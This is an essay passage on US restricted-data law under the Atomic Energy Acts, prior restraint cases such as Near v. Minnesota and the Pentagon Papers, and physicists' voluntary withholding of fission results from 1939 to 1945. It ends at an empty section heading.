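# Restricted data under the US Atomic Energy Acts and the limits on publishing dangerous science

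## Classified information, restricted data and prior restraint

Restricted data is a category in United States law that covers information about nuclear weapons, the materials that fuel them and the use of those materials to generate power. This information is secret unless the government has released it. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept an amended version in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force. Under the reading that lawyers call "born secret", such information is restricted data from the moment someone produces it, even if that person is a private individual working from library books and no official has seen the result.

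Under the restricted data rule, a citizen might work out a fact alone and have no right to print it, even though the Constitution protects the press. Most government secrets do not work this way, and neither does most American law about publishing. The dispute over the rule is part of a wider one about when a society may stop people from publishing true knowledge, who decides, and whether stopping them keeps the knowledge from coming out. Physicists faced these questions in 1939, cryptographers in the 1970s and biologists after 2001, and AI developers are facing them now.

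### How the government classifies information

Ordinary classification rests on a presidential order. The current one is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which still set the rules in August 2026, as ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) confirms. (ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, supervises the system from within the National Archives.)

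Under the order, information becomes classified when an official with authority from the president, given directly or by delegation, decides that it should be. The information must have been produced by or for the government, or the government must own or control it. It must also concern one of eight subjects, which include military plans, intelligence sources, foreign relations and weapons of mass destruction. The official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified.

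Information is classified "Confidential" if its disclosure could be expected to cause damage to national security, "Secret" if the damage would be serious, and "Top Secret" if it would be exceptionally grave. A security clearance is the government's finding that a person is eligible to see material up to a given level. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the particular information for an authorised task. A Top Secret clearance alone does not entitle a naval engineer to read Top Secret cables from an embassy.

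The order also requires the officials to set a date for declassification, usually no more than 25 years off, and forbids them to classify anything to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment. They may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly bears on national security. In practice, declassification is often delayed. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting before the panel that makes final decisions on declassification. More than half were there because an agency had missed its own deadline.

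The order's penalties, such as reprimand, dismissal and loss of access, apply to government officials, contractors, licensees and grant holders. Separate statutes can apply to an outsider who obtains a government secret. But officials cannot use the order to classify what an outsider discovers independently, because the order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it.

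Information can be restricted data even if no official has decided to classify it and the government doesn't own it. Congress defined the category by subject, and Quist concludes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that any information that fits the definition is restricted data from its origin. On his account, the government has no power to determine that something is restricted data, only to declassify it or move it to another category. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that ordinary secrets are "born in the open" and must then be classified by an official, while restricted data is secret from the start, whether it comes from a weapons laboratory or an undergraduate. The executive order leaves the whole category to the Atomic Energy Act.

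### Why courts distrust prior restraint

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to make any law abridging the freedom of speech or of the press. Courts have never read this as protecting publishers from every consequence, but they distinguish sharply between punishing someone after publication, through a criminal trial or a libel suit, and forbidding publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. A prior restraint is usually an injunction, a court order. A publisher who disobeys it can be punished for contempt.

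American courts distrust prior restraint far more than punishment after publication. This distrust goes back to English licensing, which required printers to get approval from church or state before publishing. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist whose *Commentaries* the American founders knew well, wrote that liberty of the press meant the absence of such restraints, and that anyone who published something criminal must still answer for it.

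The case law that Oakes (1982) brings together in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers* offers better reasons than history alone for treating prior restraint as worse than criminal punishment. A censor has to judge words before their effects are known. A restraint also takes effect before the law is settled, so it can suppress speech that turns out to have been lawful. Oakes quotes the legal scholar Alexander Bickel on the difference: "a criminal statute chills, prior restraint freezes." In addition, a prosecutor must persuade a jury, whereas a government that wants an injunction need only persuade a judge.

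Oakes, himself a federal appeals judge, admits that the contrast between prior restraint and later punishment is less clean than the slogan suggests, since fear of prison or a ruinous libel judgment also keeps people quiet. A deeper difficulty is that the preference for later punishment assumes the harm can be dealt with after publication. For libel it mostly can, because a newspaper can retract a false story and pay for the damage. This is much less clear when publication would give readers the means to kill on a large scale, because punishing the author doesn't take those means away. Much of the case for restraining scientific publication rests on this point.

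### Near v. Minnesota

The Supreme Court first invoked the doctrine in 1931, in a case about the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis scandal sheet published by Jay Near and Howard Guilford. They accused the police of conniving with gangsters, and wrote in viciously anti-Semitic terms. The police chief stopped vendors from selling the paper. Then, according to MTSU's *Near v. Minnesota*, the county attorney went to court to shut it down. A 1925 Minnesota law let a judge suppress a "malicious, scandalous, and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A publisher's only defense was to prove that the charges were true and that he had printed them with good motives and for justifiable ends.

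The Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote in the Court's opinion (edited text in Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*) that this procedure was in substance censorship, whether or not the stories were true. Some of the paper's reporting did help convict a local gangster. Hughes reasoned that if a judge could demand proof of truth and good motive before a paper appeared, a legislature could go on to let officials decide which ends were justifiable, and it would be only a step from there to a complete system of censorship. Officials whom the paper had wronged could sue for libel.

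Justice Pierce Butler's dissent raised a difficulty that persists. Blackstone had objected to a licenser, an administrator who could ban a book at will, whereas Minnesota had used a judge, in regular proceedings, against a paper whose past issues had already shown its character. The majority thought the two were the same evil. Vincent Blasi, a law professor whom Oakes cites with approval, later argued that injunctions and licences share a premise no free society should accept, namely that speech is an abnormally dangerous force.

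Hughes allowed exceptions to the prohibition. In wartime, he wrote, nobody would question that a government might prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops." He also excepted obscenity and incitement to violence. The remark about troopships did not decide the case, which concerned Minneapolis gangsters, but the government has relied on it ever since. A sailing date is a single fact about the government's own movements. It is plainly useful to an enemy, and it loses its value once the ship has docked. A physical law or a laboratory method stays useful for much longer, and other people can discover it independently.

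### The Pentagon Papers

Forty years later the government asked the courts to extend the wartime exception to a work of history. Daniel Ellsberg had given the press a classified study of how the United States came to fight in Vietnam. The study filled 47 volumes and some 7,000 pages, and contained nothing later than 1968. The *New York Times* began publishing material from it in June 1971. The government waited until the third instalment had gone to press, then won a temporary order that halted the series, and sued the *Washington Post* as well. According to Oakes, no administration had tried to restrain a major newspaper before.

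Murray Gurfein, the trial judge in New York and a wartime intelligence officer, refused to extend the ban. Five of the eight appeals judges voted to send the case back to him for further hearings, and Oakes was one of the three who voted against. The Supreme Court heard argument on 26 June and ruled for the newspapers, six to three, on 30 June.

In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held in a short unsigned opinion that there is a heavy presumption against any prior restraint, and that the government had not met its burden of justifying one. The six justices in the majority each explained their reasons in separate opinions, which do not agree. Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no restraint on the press at all. William Brennan would have allowed one only on proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something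 like the endangering of a transport ship already at sea. He was willing to assume that modern weapons might justify suppressing, even in peacetime, information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, but the government had not even alleged such a danger.

Potter Stewart wrote the test that lasted. He was convinced that the government was right about some of the documents, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people." He therefore concluded that the First Amendment required the Court to allow publication. Read strictly, his test excludes damage that depends on what a third party later chooses to do, damage that takes a decade, and a quarrel with an ally, which diplomats can usually repair. Only Byron White joined the opinion, so it was never the holding of a majority, but it gained influence. In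 1976, in a case about press coverage of a murder trial, Brennan, Stewart and Thurgood Marshall treated it as the test for military secrets.

White and Marshall gave weight to the absence of a statute authorising injunctions against newspapers. The administration had relied instead on the president's powers over foreign affairs and as commander in chief. White was sure that publication would do substantial damage, but he still voted against the government, "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization." Marshall thought the real issue was who makes the law. Congress had refused in 1917 to let the president prohibit the publication of defence information by proclamation, and Marshall did not think a court should grant a power that Congress had withheld.

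This reasoning helped the *Times*, but it offers much less to someone who wants to publish restricted data. Marshall's footnote listing other laws by which Congress had punished dangerous disclosures begins with the Atomic Energy Act. Zhang and Henderson point out that the Act also allows the Attorney General to seek an injunction against anyone about to violate it. A judge in a nuclear case would therefore have the kind of statute that White had looked for and not found, and in 1979 a judge did issue an injunction against the magazine *The Progressive*. The 1971 decision left open whether a statute can lower the constitutional standard for an injunction. White had said only that he would not allow the injunction against the *Times* without a statute, while Black and Douglas thought that no statute would be enough.

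White added that the government could still prosecute after losing the injunction, and that he would have had no difficulty upholding convictions on facts too weak to justify a prior restraint. One of the statutes he cited makes it a crime to publish classified information about codes and ciphers. He also doubted that an injunction would have achieved much, because publication had begun and many unauthorised people already had copies.

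Former government employees have less protection. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld an order that barred Victor Marchetti, a former Central Intelligence Agency employee, from publishing classified material in a book. The court relied on the secrecy agreements he had signed, whereas a private person who works out restricted data independently has signed no such agreement. Oakes records that the agency at first objected to 339 items in Marchetti's book and gradually reduced the number to 168, which the publisher left out.

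### Information hazards and dual-use research

The Pentagon Papers held secrets about the government's own conduct. Scientific knowledge is harder to contain because anyone can discover it. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when people spread true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of his examples is a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, which would be of little use to a bomb-maker if it were inaccurate.

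Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. Calling research dual-use implies nothing about the scientist's motives. For example, a study of how a flu virus comes to spread among mammals may help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early, but the same findings might help someone make one.

Stewart's test works poorly for either. A published method would lead to catastrophe only if a reader chose to use it that way, probably after years of work, so the damage would hardly be direct or immediate, even if it were irreparable. A court that applied the test strictly would allow almost any scientific paper to be published, but if it relaxed the test, it would have to guess what unknown readers might do. Brennan thought the First Amendment ruled out restraints based on such conjecture.

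## Physicists withhold their own results, 1939 to 1945

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus with neutrons. Within weeks other laboratories had confirmed that each splitting, or fission, releases a large amount of energy. If it also released neutrons, these could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. No American law dealt with such knowledge. Physicists were the first to try to stop it from spreading, by withholding their own results.

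### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from the participants' letters and cables. It began in 1935, when Szilard proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British colleagues thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. He had also patented the idea, which made them suspect he was after money.

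By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he raised the matter with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" As Szilard remembered it, both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the fission work in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed to hold back results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

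The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to go with the majority and asked the journal to delay printing. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, on which the possibility of a chain reaction depended. He also thought that withholding the American results would put pressure on the French physicists, since the Americans could read French results without sharing their own.

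### The plan to delay printing, and Joliot-Curie's refusal

At the end of March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled a plan to his friend Hans Halban in Joliot-Curie's laboratory. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, but the journals would wait to print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The date a journal received a paper would prove who had made the discovery first, so nobody would lose credit by waiting.

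The plan quickly won support, including from two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to the plan. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper, also joined.

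The French cabled around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Carnegie group's work. A news service had misled them by wrongly describing their discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie group's. The Carnegie physicists had seen only a few delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled an explanation, but Joliot-Curie's final answer was that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish.

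The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), attributed the French team's refusal to a letter that the *Physical Review* had printed before all the Americans joined the agreement. Weart gathers several other reasons from the team's recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team expected nuclear power long before any bomb and needed to publish first to raise money for it. They doubted that everyone would keep to such an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, it came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and an approach from Fermi or Bohr might have impressed them more. They also thought that manuscripts circulating in four countries would soon reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

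*Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission on 22 April. The true figure is about two and a half, and the Columbia group's estimate of two had made a chain reaction look barely possible. The French paper made the danger seem greater than the evidence warranted. It convinced many physicists, and its publication helped to start official research in Britain and Germany. In Britain, George Thomson warned his government and began experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office.

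### The government declines to act

When war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its journals carried on much as before. President Roosevelt set up a small Advisory Committee on Uranium that autumn, and Szilard asked it to do something about secrecy. He pointed out that physicists who had not yet made their names would sacrifice a great deal by not publishing, and suggested a fund to supplement their salaries. The committee did not take this up. At its meeting in late April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, attending as an observer, suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

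Szilard had already begun withholding work. In February he asked the *Physical Review* to hold his long paper on how a nuclear reactor might work. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The reactors they had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the measurement suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper. This time George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had judged secrecy hopeless a year earlier, took Szilard's side, and Fermi gave in.

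The other famous withheld paper came from Louis Turner at Princeton, who sent Szilard a copy in late May 1940. Turner predicted that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which wrongly implied that officials were organising a system of censorship. Turner then asked the journal to delay publishing his paper.

A few weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and, on Weart's account, had failed to see the connection with fission. Their letter showed that self-censorship could fail even among very able physicists, because it depends on each author recognising what is dangerous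 in their own work.

### Breit's review committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee so that withholding results would not depend on each author's judgment. According to the Smyth Report, he made the proposal at an April 1940 meeting of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Weart places it around the beginning of June. The system was running by that summer.

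Journal editors sent possibly sensitive papers on fission to Breit. He usually circulated them by mail to a subcommittee and then told the editors whether to print them. The parent committee covered every field of possible military interest. Harmless papers were published, and sensitive ones went to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

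In a 1975 interview (AIP, *Gregory Breit*), Breit recalled that he had described his subcommittee as dealing with isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium. Szilard had argued for five years for a system for withholding results, but Breit recalled that he did not bring him in because there was some prejudice against him.

The subcommittee included Lyman Briggs, who ran a government laboratory and chaired the president's uranium committee, so Weart slightly overstates the case when he calls the arrangement the work of physicists alone, with no government participation. Voluntary censorship was the main safeguard only briefly. In June 1940 a new federal body, the National Defense Research Committee under the engineer Vannevar Bush, took over uranium research, and according to the Nuclear Museum, Bush blocked further articles on the subject. Breit's system was still nominally in force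 in June 1945, but by then there was almost nothing to review because most American physicists had gone into war work.

### Did silence mislead the German programme?

Defenders of the physicists' silence usually cite graphite. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite and concluded that it would not work as a moderator. The Germans turned to heavy water, which is scarce, and never obtained enough. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, attributes the switch to Bothe's error. Weart thinks publishing the American absorption figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist thinks the German effort might have gone very differently.

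Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-examined the German wartime reports and reached a different conclusion. Bothe did overestimate the absorption, but so did the Americans in their later wartime work, because both sides relied on the same faulty measurement of another property of carbon. Bothe's graphite was also less pure than any that Fermi's team considered, and it really was impractical for a reactor. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the impurity within months. The German army knew about the impurity when it reviewed the project in February 1942, and judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany was short of coke, the raw material for graphite, and needed it for steel. The army also saw no prospect that the work would soon affect the war.

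The withheld number was not new to the Germans, because Werner Heisenberg had predicted it from theory before Anderson and Fermi measured it. Park and colleagues think the Americans arrived at it partly through errors in their experiment. After the war, Heisenberg blamed Bothe for the choice of heavy water.

The account based on the wartime reports is more convincing than the older story, but withholding the American results may still have had some value. Bothe took his result to mean that Heisenberg's prediction was wrong. If he had seen an American measurement that agreed with the prediction, he would have had reason to suspect his sample, and the Germans might have started looking for purer graphite a year before the army's review. They would still have had to find suitable coke to make it from, and the Americans themselves nearly gave up on graphite before they found an exceptionally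 pure raw material in Pennsylvania.

### Flerov reads the silence

Soviet physicists followed the Western journals closely. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian describes how two of them estimated how much material a bomb would need, using a method that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in England, had published. Peierls wrote in his memoirs that he had wondered whether to publish it.

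Georgii Flerov, who had helped discover a form of fission in 1940, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union start its own. Peierls describes this in The New York Review of Books, in a 1995 review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

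This took less detection than popular accounts suggest, including the Linda Hall Library's, which calls it "almost Holmesian". TIME had reported during the war that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all the country's scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Although Breit could keep the word uranium out of his subcommittee's name, he could not hide that a whole subject had disappeared from the journals.

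It is much less certain that Flerov's letter moved Stalin. Peierls doubts that it would have made a difference by itself. In October 1941 Moscow had received a British report, through a spy in London, that a bomb was feasible, and did nothing with it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Holloway gives weight to separate information about German work that later reached Stalin, who ordered a project in September 1942. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, credit the advice of scientists backed by intelligence. Flerov could learn from the silence that a project probably existed, but nothing about how to build a bomb, and spies supplied that information.

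### Compartmentalization and its costs

Compartmentalization means giving each person only the information their own task requires. Quist traces it to Bush's committee, whose civilian leaders adopted it in 1940 to persuade the armed services that academics could keep secrets, although Manhattan Project scientists later complained of it as a military imposition. The committee's secretary later judged the strict form unnecessary, but he thought it had probably made the services more willing to share information.

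The army took over the bomb project in 1942, and General Leslie Groves, who led the project, applied the rule to everything. Laboratories in Chicago and at Los Alamos needed elaborate protocols to exchange results. Quist records at least one significant delay and reports an allegation that the rule nearly led to an accidental chain reaction at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

The secrecy hid the project from the public and most of the government, but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Compartmentalization limits what one informant can betray, but it gives little protection when the informant's job requires knowing the central facts.

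### The Smyth Report and the first declassification rules

On 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published a general account of the project by Henry Smyth, a physicist who had worked on it. Smyth justified the book in his preface by saying that citizens would have to decide what to do about atomic energy and needed scientists who could explain it to them. Groves also wanted the book to limit what others disclosed. In his foreword, he told readers that it contained all the scientific information that could safely be released, and warned of severe penalties for anyone who disclosed more.

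Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, had drawn up rules for what the report could include. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* sets them out in three groups. An item had to help readers understand the project or be of real scientific use. It had to be something that competent scientists already knew or could work out. And it had to have no real bearing on making bombs, or be something that fifteen people in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover within a year. Quist says an item had to pass a test in every group, but the text he prints joins the last two groups with "or", which would allow much more to be published. The rules excluded the construction of the bomb itself. Peierls still counts the report among the public sources that helped Soviet scientists choose between possible methods.

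In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a general policy on declassification. Tolman assembled a committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, and it reported within weeks. The committee did not believe that concealing scientific information could add to national security in the long term. It saw good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later.

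Its criteria for release included the progress of science and technology, and whether outsiders already knew a fact or could easily find it out. It counted harm to military security, to the American position in international talks and to the government's patents as reasons against release. It considered and rejected a further ground for release, that some information cannot be kept secret. It then sorted the project's subjects into those the government could release at once, those it might release and those it should keep secret.

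President Truman approved the policy, and the first guide appeared in March 1946. The army at first refused to allow publication of anything the guide did not expressly list as unclassified. The scientists objected that the guide was meant to leave the details to expert reviewers, and they prevailed. By the end of the year officials had declassified about 500 documents. Within the project all atomic information had been secret by default, and Quist notes that officials gave little thought to the principles of classification until they had to decide what to release.

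### Why restraint failed in 1939 and held in 1940

Neither attempt involved many people. In early 1939, according to Weart, only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were doing the decisive kind of experiment, and an agreement between them would have covered most of what mattered. One refusal was still enough to end the attempt, because once the French had published, the others gained little by waiting. Philosophers have since described this problem formally. Breit's plan was easier to carry out because it relied on the editors of American journals, who could stop a paper even if its authors had not seen the danger.

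The physicists' aims had also converged. In 1939 Szilard asked colleagues to make a sacrifice against a threat that Fermi, Bohr and Joliot-Curie all thought remote. In June 1940 Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Breit did not have to persuade Joliot-Curie, because French scientists had stopped publishing on fission when their country went to war. By the time the American editors agreed to Breit's plan, German troops were pursuing what remained of the French army.

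## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 creates restricted data

When the war ended, the army still controlled almost everything the United States knew about atomic energy, and its wartime security rules still bound the scientists who had done the work. Congress had to decide who would run the project in peacetime and how much of its knowledge others could have. In October 1945 the War Department proposed the May-Johnson bill, which would have created a nine-member commission with sweeping authority over research and production. The department hoped Congress would pass it quickly, but scientists attacked it, senators quarrelled over jurisdiction, and the bill failed after two days of House hearings.

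The scientists thought the public misunderstood the secret of the bomb. They told the House that other countries could discover the basic science in time, and that everyone already knew the most important fact, that a bomb would work. That left only the engineering know-how and the direction of American research to protect. Nine young physicists wrote a manuscript to show that scientific secrecy was futile. The manuscript soon became a test of how freely people could write in the nuclear age, as the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012). Fermi, who had twice withheld results during the campaign for secrecy, warned that the country would lose its scientific lead "unless research is free and outside of control."

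### McMahon's line between science and technique

Senator Brien McMahon, chair of a new Special Committee on Atomic Energy, introduced a rival bill on 20 December 1945. Richard Hewlett, a historian of the Atomic Energy Commission, finds that concern for scientific freedom dominated the first draft. His study of the bill's progress appears in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), published by the House Committee on Government Operations. The draft's section on information, titled "Dissemination of Information", divided atomic knowledge into two kinds.

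"Basic scientific information" was to be free to everyone. It covered theoretical knowledge in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, and "all results capable of accomplishment," but not the techniques for accomplishing them. Those techniques were "related technical information," which the new commission could restrict in the interest of national security, within the meaning of the Espionage Act of 1917. The atomic scientists endorsed this approach. McMahon was much stricter about materials, and proposed to end all private ownership of fissionable material and of the plants that used it.

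Quist reports that Congress found it difficult to draw the line between the two kinds of information. The physicists' experience before the war shows why. In 1939 Szilard had most wanted to withhold the number of neutrons that each fission releases. Under McMahon's definition that number is a result, so anyone could have published it. Turner's prediction that a reactor could make a new fissionable element was theoretical knowledge, so it could also have been published. Yet these were among the most useful facts that a country starting a bomb project could have learned, because its decision to look for the methods that the definition protected might depend on a single published result.

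### The Espionage Act and the spy scare

The bill also relied on the Espionage Act to punish people who disclosed restricted techniques, and Secretary of War Robert Patterson told McMahon's committee that this law was too weak. He said it did not clearly prohibit even a government employee from passing on military information in conversation or in a private letter, unless prosecutors could show subversive intent. He added that it did not forbid communicating militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered or developed themselves. The committee heard this testimony about private discoveries before it rewrote the bill, which matters to the later argument about what Congress intended.

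The courts had recently read the Espionage Act narrowly. In 1945 a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Heine, who had sent Germany detailed reports on the American aircraft industry. He had compiled them from magazines, trade catalogues, letters to manufacturers and talks with attendants at the New York World's Fair, and anyone could lawfully have done the same. According to an article by the legal scholar Mary Cheh, which the House committee reprinted, committee members also doubted that prosecutors could use the Act to protect atomic information in peacetime.

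Early in 1946, while the committee was at work, the press reported that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with evidence of a spy ring. Canadian authorities announced the arrest of 22 people, none of them American citizens, in connection with passing American atomic information to the Soviet Union. Hewlett thinks the news reinforced the senators' existing leaning, since they had always worried more about "the secret" than about scientific freedom.

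In April the committee rewrote the bill and replaced its separate categories of scientific and technical information with a single new one, restricted data. The senators changed the information section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Wellerstein calls the new section "draconian" in *Liminal 1946* (2013), a timeline on his blog Restricted Data. The senators also ranked the Act's general aims, such as raising living standards and promoting peace, below the "paramount objective" of national defence and security.

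American foreign policy was moving in the other direction. That spring the State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a plan for international control that depended on physical control of materials and explicitly not on secrecy. The senators chose both, keeping McMahon's government monopoly over materials and adding close control of information.

The House was even more suspicious, and conservatives there charged that the bill was a liberal plot to give the secret to the Soviet Union. They tried to return the whole project to the army for five years, bar the declassification of military information, and require a unanimous vote of the commissioners to remove anything from the restricted category. Most of these amendments failed on the floor or in conference with the Senate, often narrowly, and a motion that might have killed the bill failed by nine votes. Two changes survived.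 One required the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to investigate people before they joined the Commission or had access to its restricted data. The other raised the maximum penalty for spying from twenty years in prison to death. Scientists who had regretted McMahon's April retreat now depended on him to save the bill, which became law on 1 August 1946.

### What section 10 provides

Section 10 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* contains the information rules. It opens by instructing the new Atomic Energy Commission to control the spread of restricted data in order to protect the nation's defence and security. Two principles were to guide the Commission.

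The first of the Act's two principles on information barred the United States from exchanging information with other nations about the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards against its destructive use were in place. The ban covered Britain, a wartime partner, as well as the Soviet Union. The second principle was that the dissemination of scientific and technical information "should be permitted and encouraged," because scientific progress depends on the free exchange of ideas and criticism.

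These two principles conflict, since what an American physicist publishes for colleagues in Chicago can also be read in Moscow. The wording favours restriction. The ban on exchange is absolute until Congress lifts it, whereas the encouragement to publish is advice to the Commission on using its discretion. Both principles apply only so far as they are consistent with the policy of control.

The Act defines restricted data in two parts. The first covers "all data concerning" the making and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power. The second excludes data the Commission decides it can release "without adversely affecting the common defense and security." Quist calls this a severe test. Read literally, it gives no weight to the benefits of publication, so a paper that would help a thousand American engineers and one foreign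 bomb-maker has to stay secret. Congress loosened the wording in 1954.

The Act's criminal provisions apply to anyone who, "lawfully or unlawfully, having possession of, access to, control over, or being entrusted with" a document, model, note or piece of information that incorporates restricted data, discloses it to someone else with a guilty state of mind (scienter). The words "lawfully or unlawfully" rule out the defence that the person obtained the information honestly, whether at work or in some other way.

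Congress set two levels of guilt based on the offender's state of mind. The more serious crime was disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for any foreign nation. It usually carried a maximum of twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine. A court could impose death or life imprisonment only if the jury recommended it and the offender had intended to injure the United States, so a person who meant only to help an ally could not be executed.

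The lesser crime requires no such purpose, only that the person had "reason to believe" that someone would use the data to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. This provision is the more threatening one for an author or editor, because a scientist who wishes no harm may still have reason to believe that foreign governments read the journals. The advantage does not have to be military either, and a better reactor design is an advantage to any country that wants cheap electricity.

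Section 10 also made it a crime to acquire restricted data, or to steal, alter or destroy certain records containing it, but only with the more serious kind of intent. A physicist who worked out a weapon principle and told nobody therefore committed no offence under these clauses. One who told a colleague could be convicted only if a prosecutor proved one of the two states of mind.

As a last safeguard, a prosecution could begin only on the Attorney General's express direction, and only after the Attorney General had advised the Commission about the case. Because the definition of restricted data was so wide, it mattered that a local prosecutor could not decide alone that a lecture on reactors was a crime. But authors' protection under the clause depended on the Attorney General's judgment, and they could not learn from it in advance what was safe to print.

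### The words behind the born-secret reading

The reading of restricted data as "born secret" or "born classified" comes from combining the two parts of the Act's definition. Neither phrase appears in the Act, which does not call restricted data "classified" either. The first part of the definition covers "all data" on three subjects, with no limit based on who produced or owns the data or whether they have already been published. The second part releases data only after the Commission has made a determination. When someone produces a new fact about the manufacture of plutonium, for example, the Commission cannot yet have made a determination about it. The fact is therefore restricted data from the start and remains so until the Commission acts.

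As Quist understands the rationale, a new atomic discovery might matter so much to national security that control has to begin before any official has had time to look at it.

Hewlett suggests a more mundane origin. By 1946 the Manhattan Project had already classified all information on the three subjects, and the information stayed secret unless someone acted to release it. The committee wrote this existing arrangement into its definition. Hewlett calls this "the seed" of the born-classified idea. The definition accurately described the papers in the army's safes, and applying it to them involved no private citizen. But because the statute was permanent, it also covered papers not yet written, including those by people with no connection to the government.

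The Commission took over from the army in January 1947 and, according to Hewlett, worked on the born-classified assumption without using the term. Officials had to review virtually every one of hundreds of thousands of wartime documents before releasing it, and more than a year passed before a substantial amount came out. In August 1948, after pressure from scientists, the Commission opened mathematics, instrumentation and much of physics and biology. It still kept back research that involved the fission process, weapons or the properties of the heaviest elements, which in effect ruled out unclassified work on uranium, plutonium and reactors.

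### Newman's attack and the case for the section

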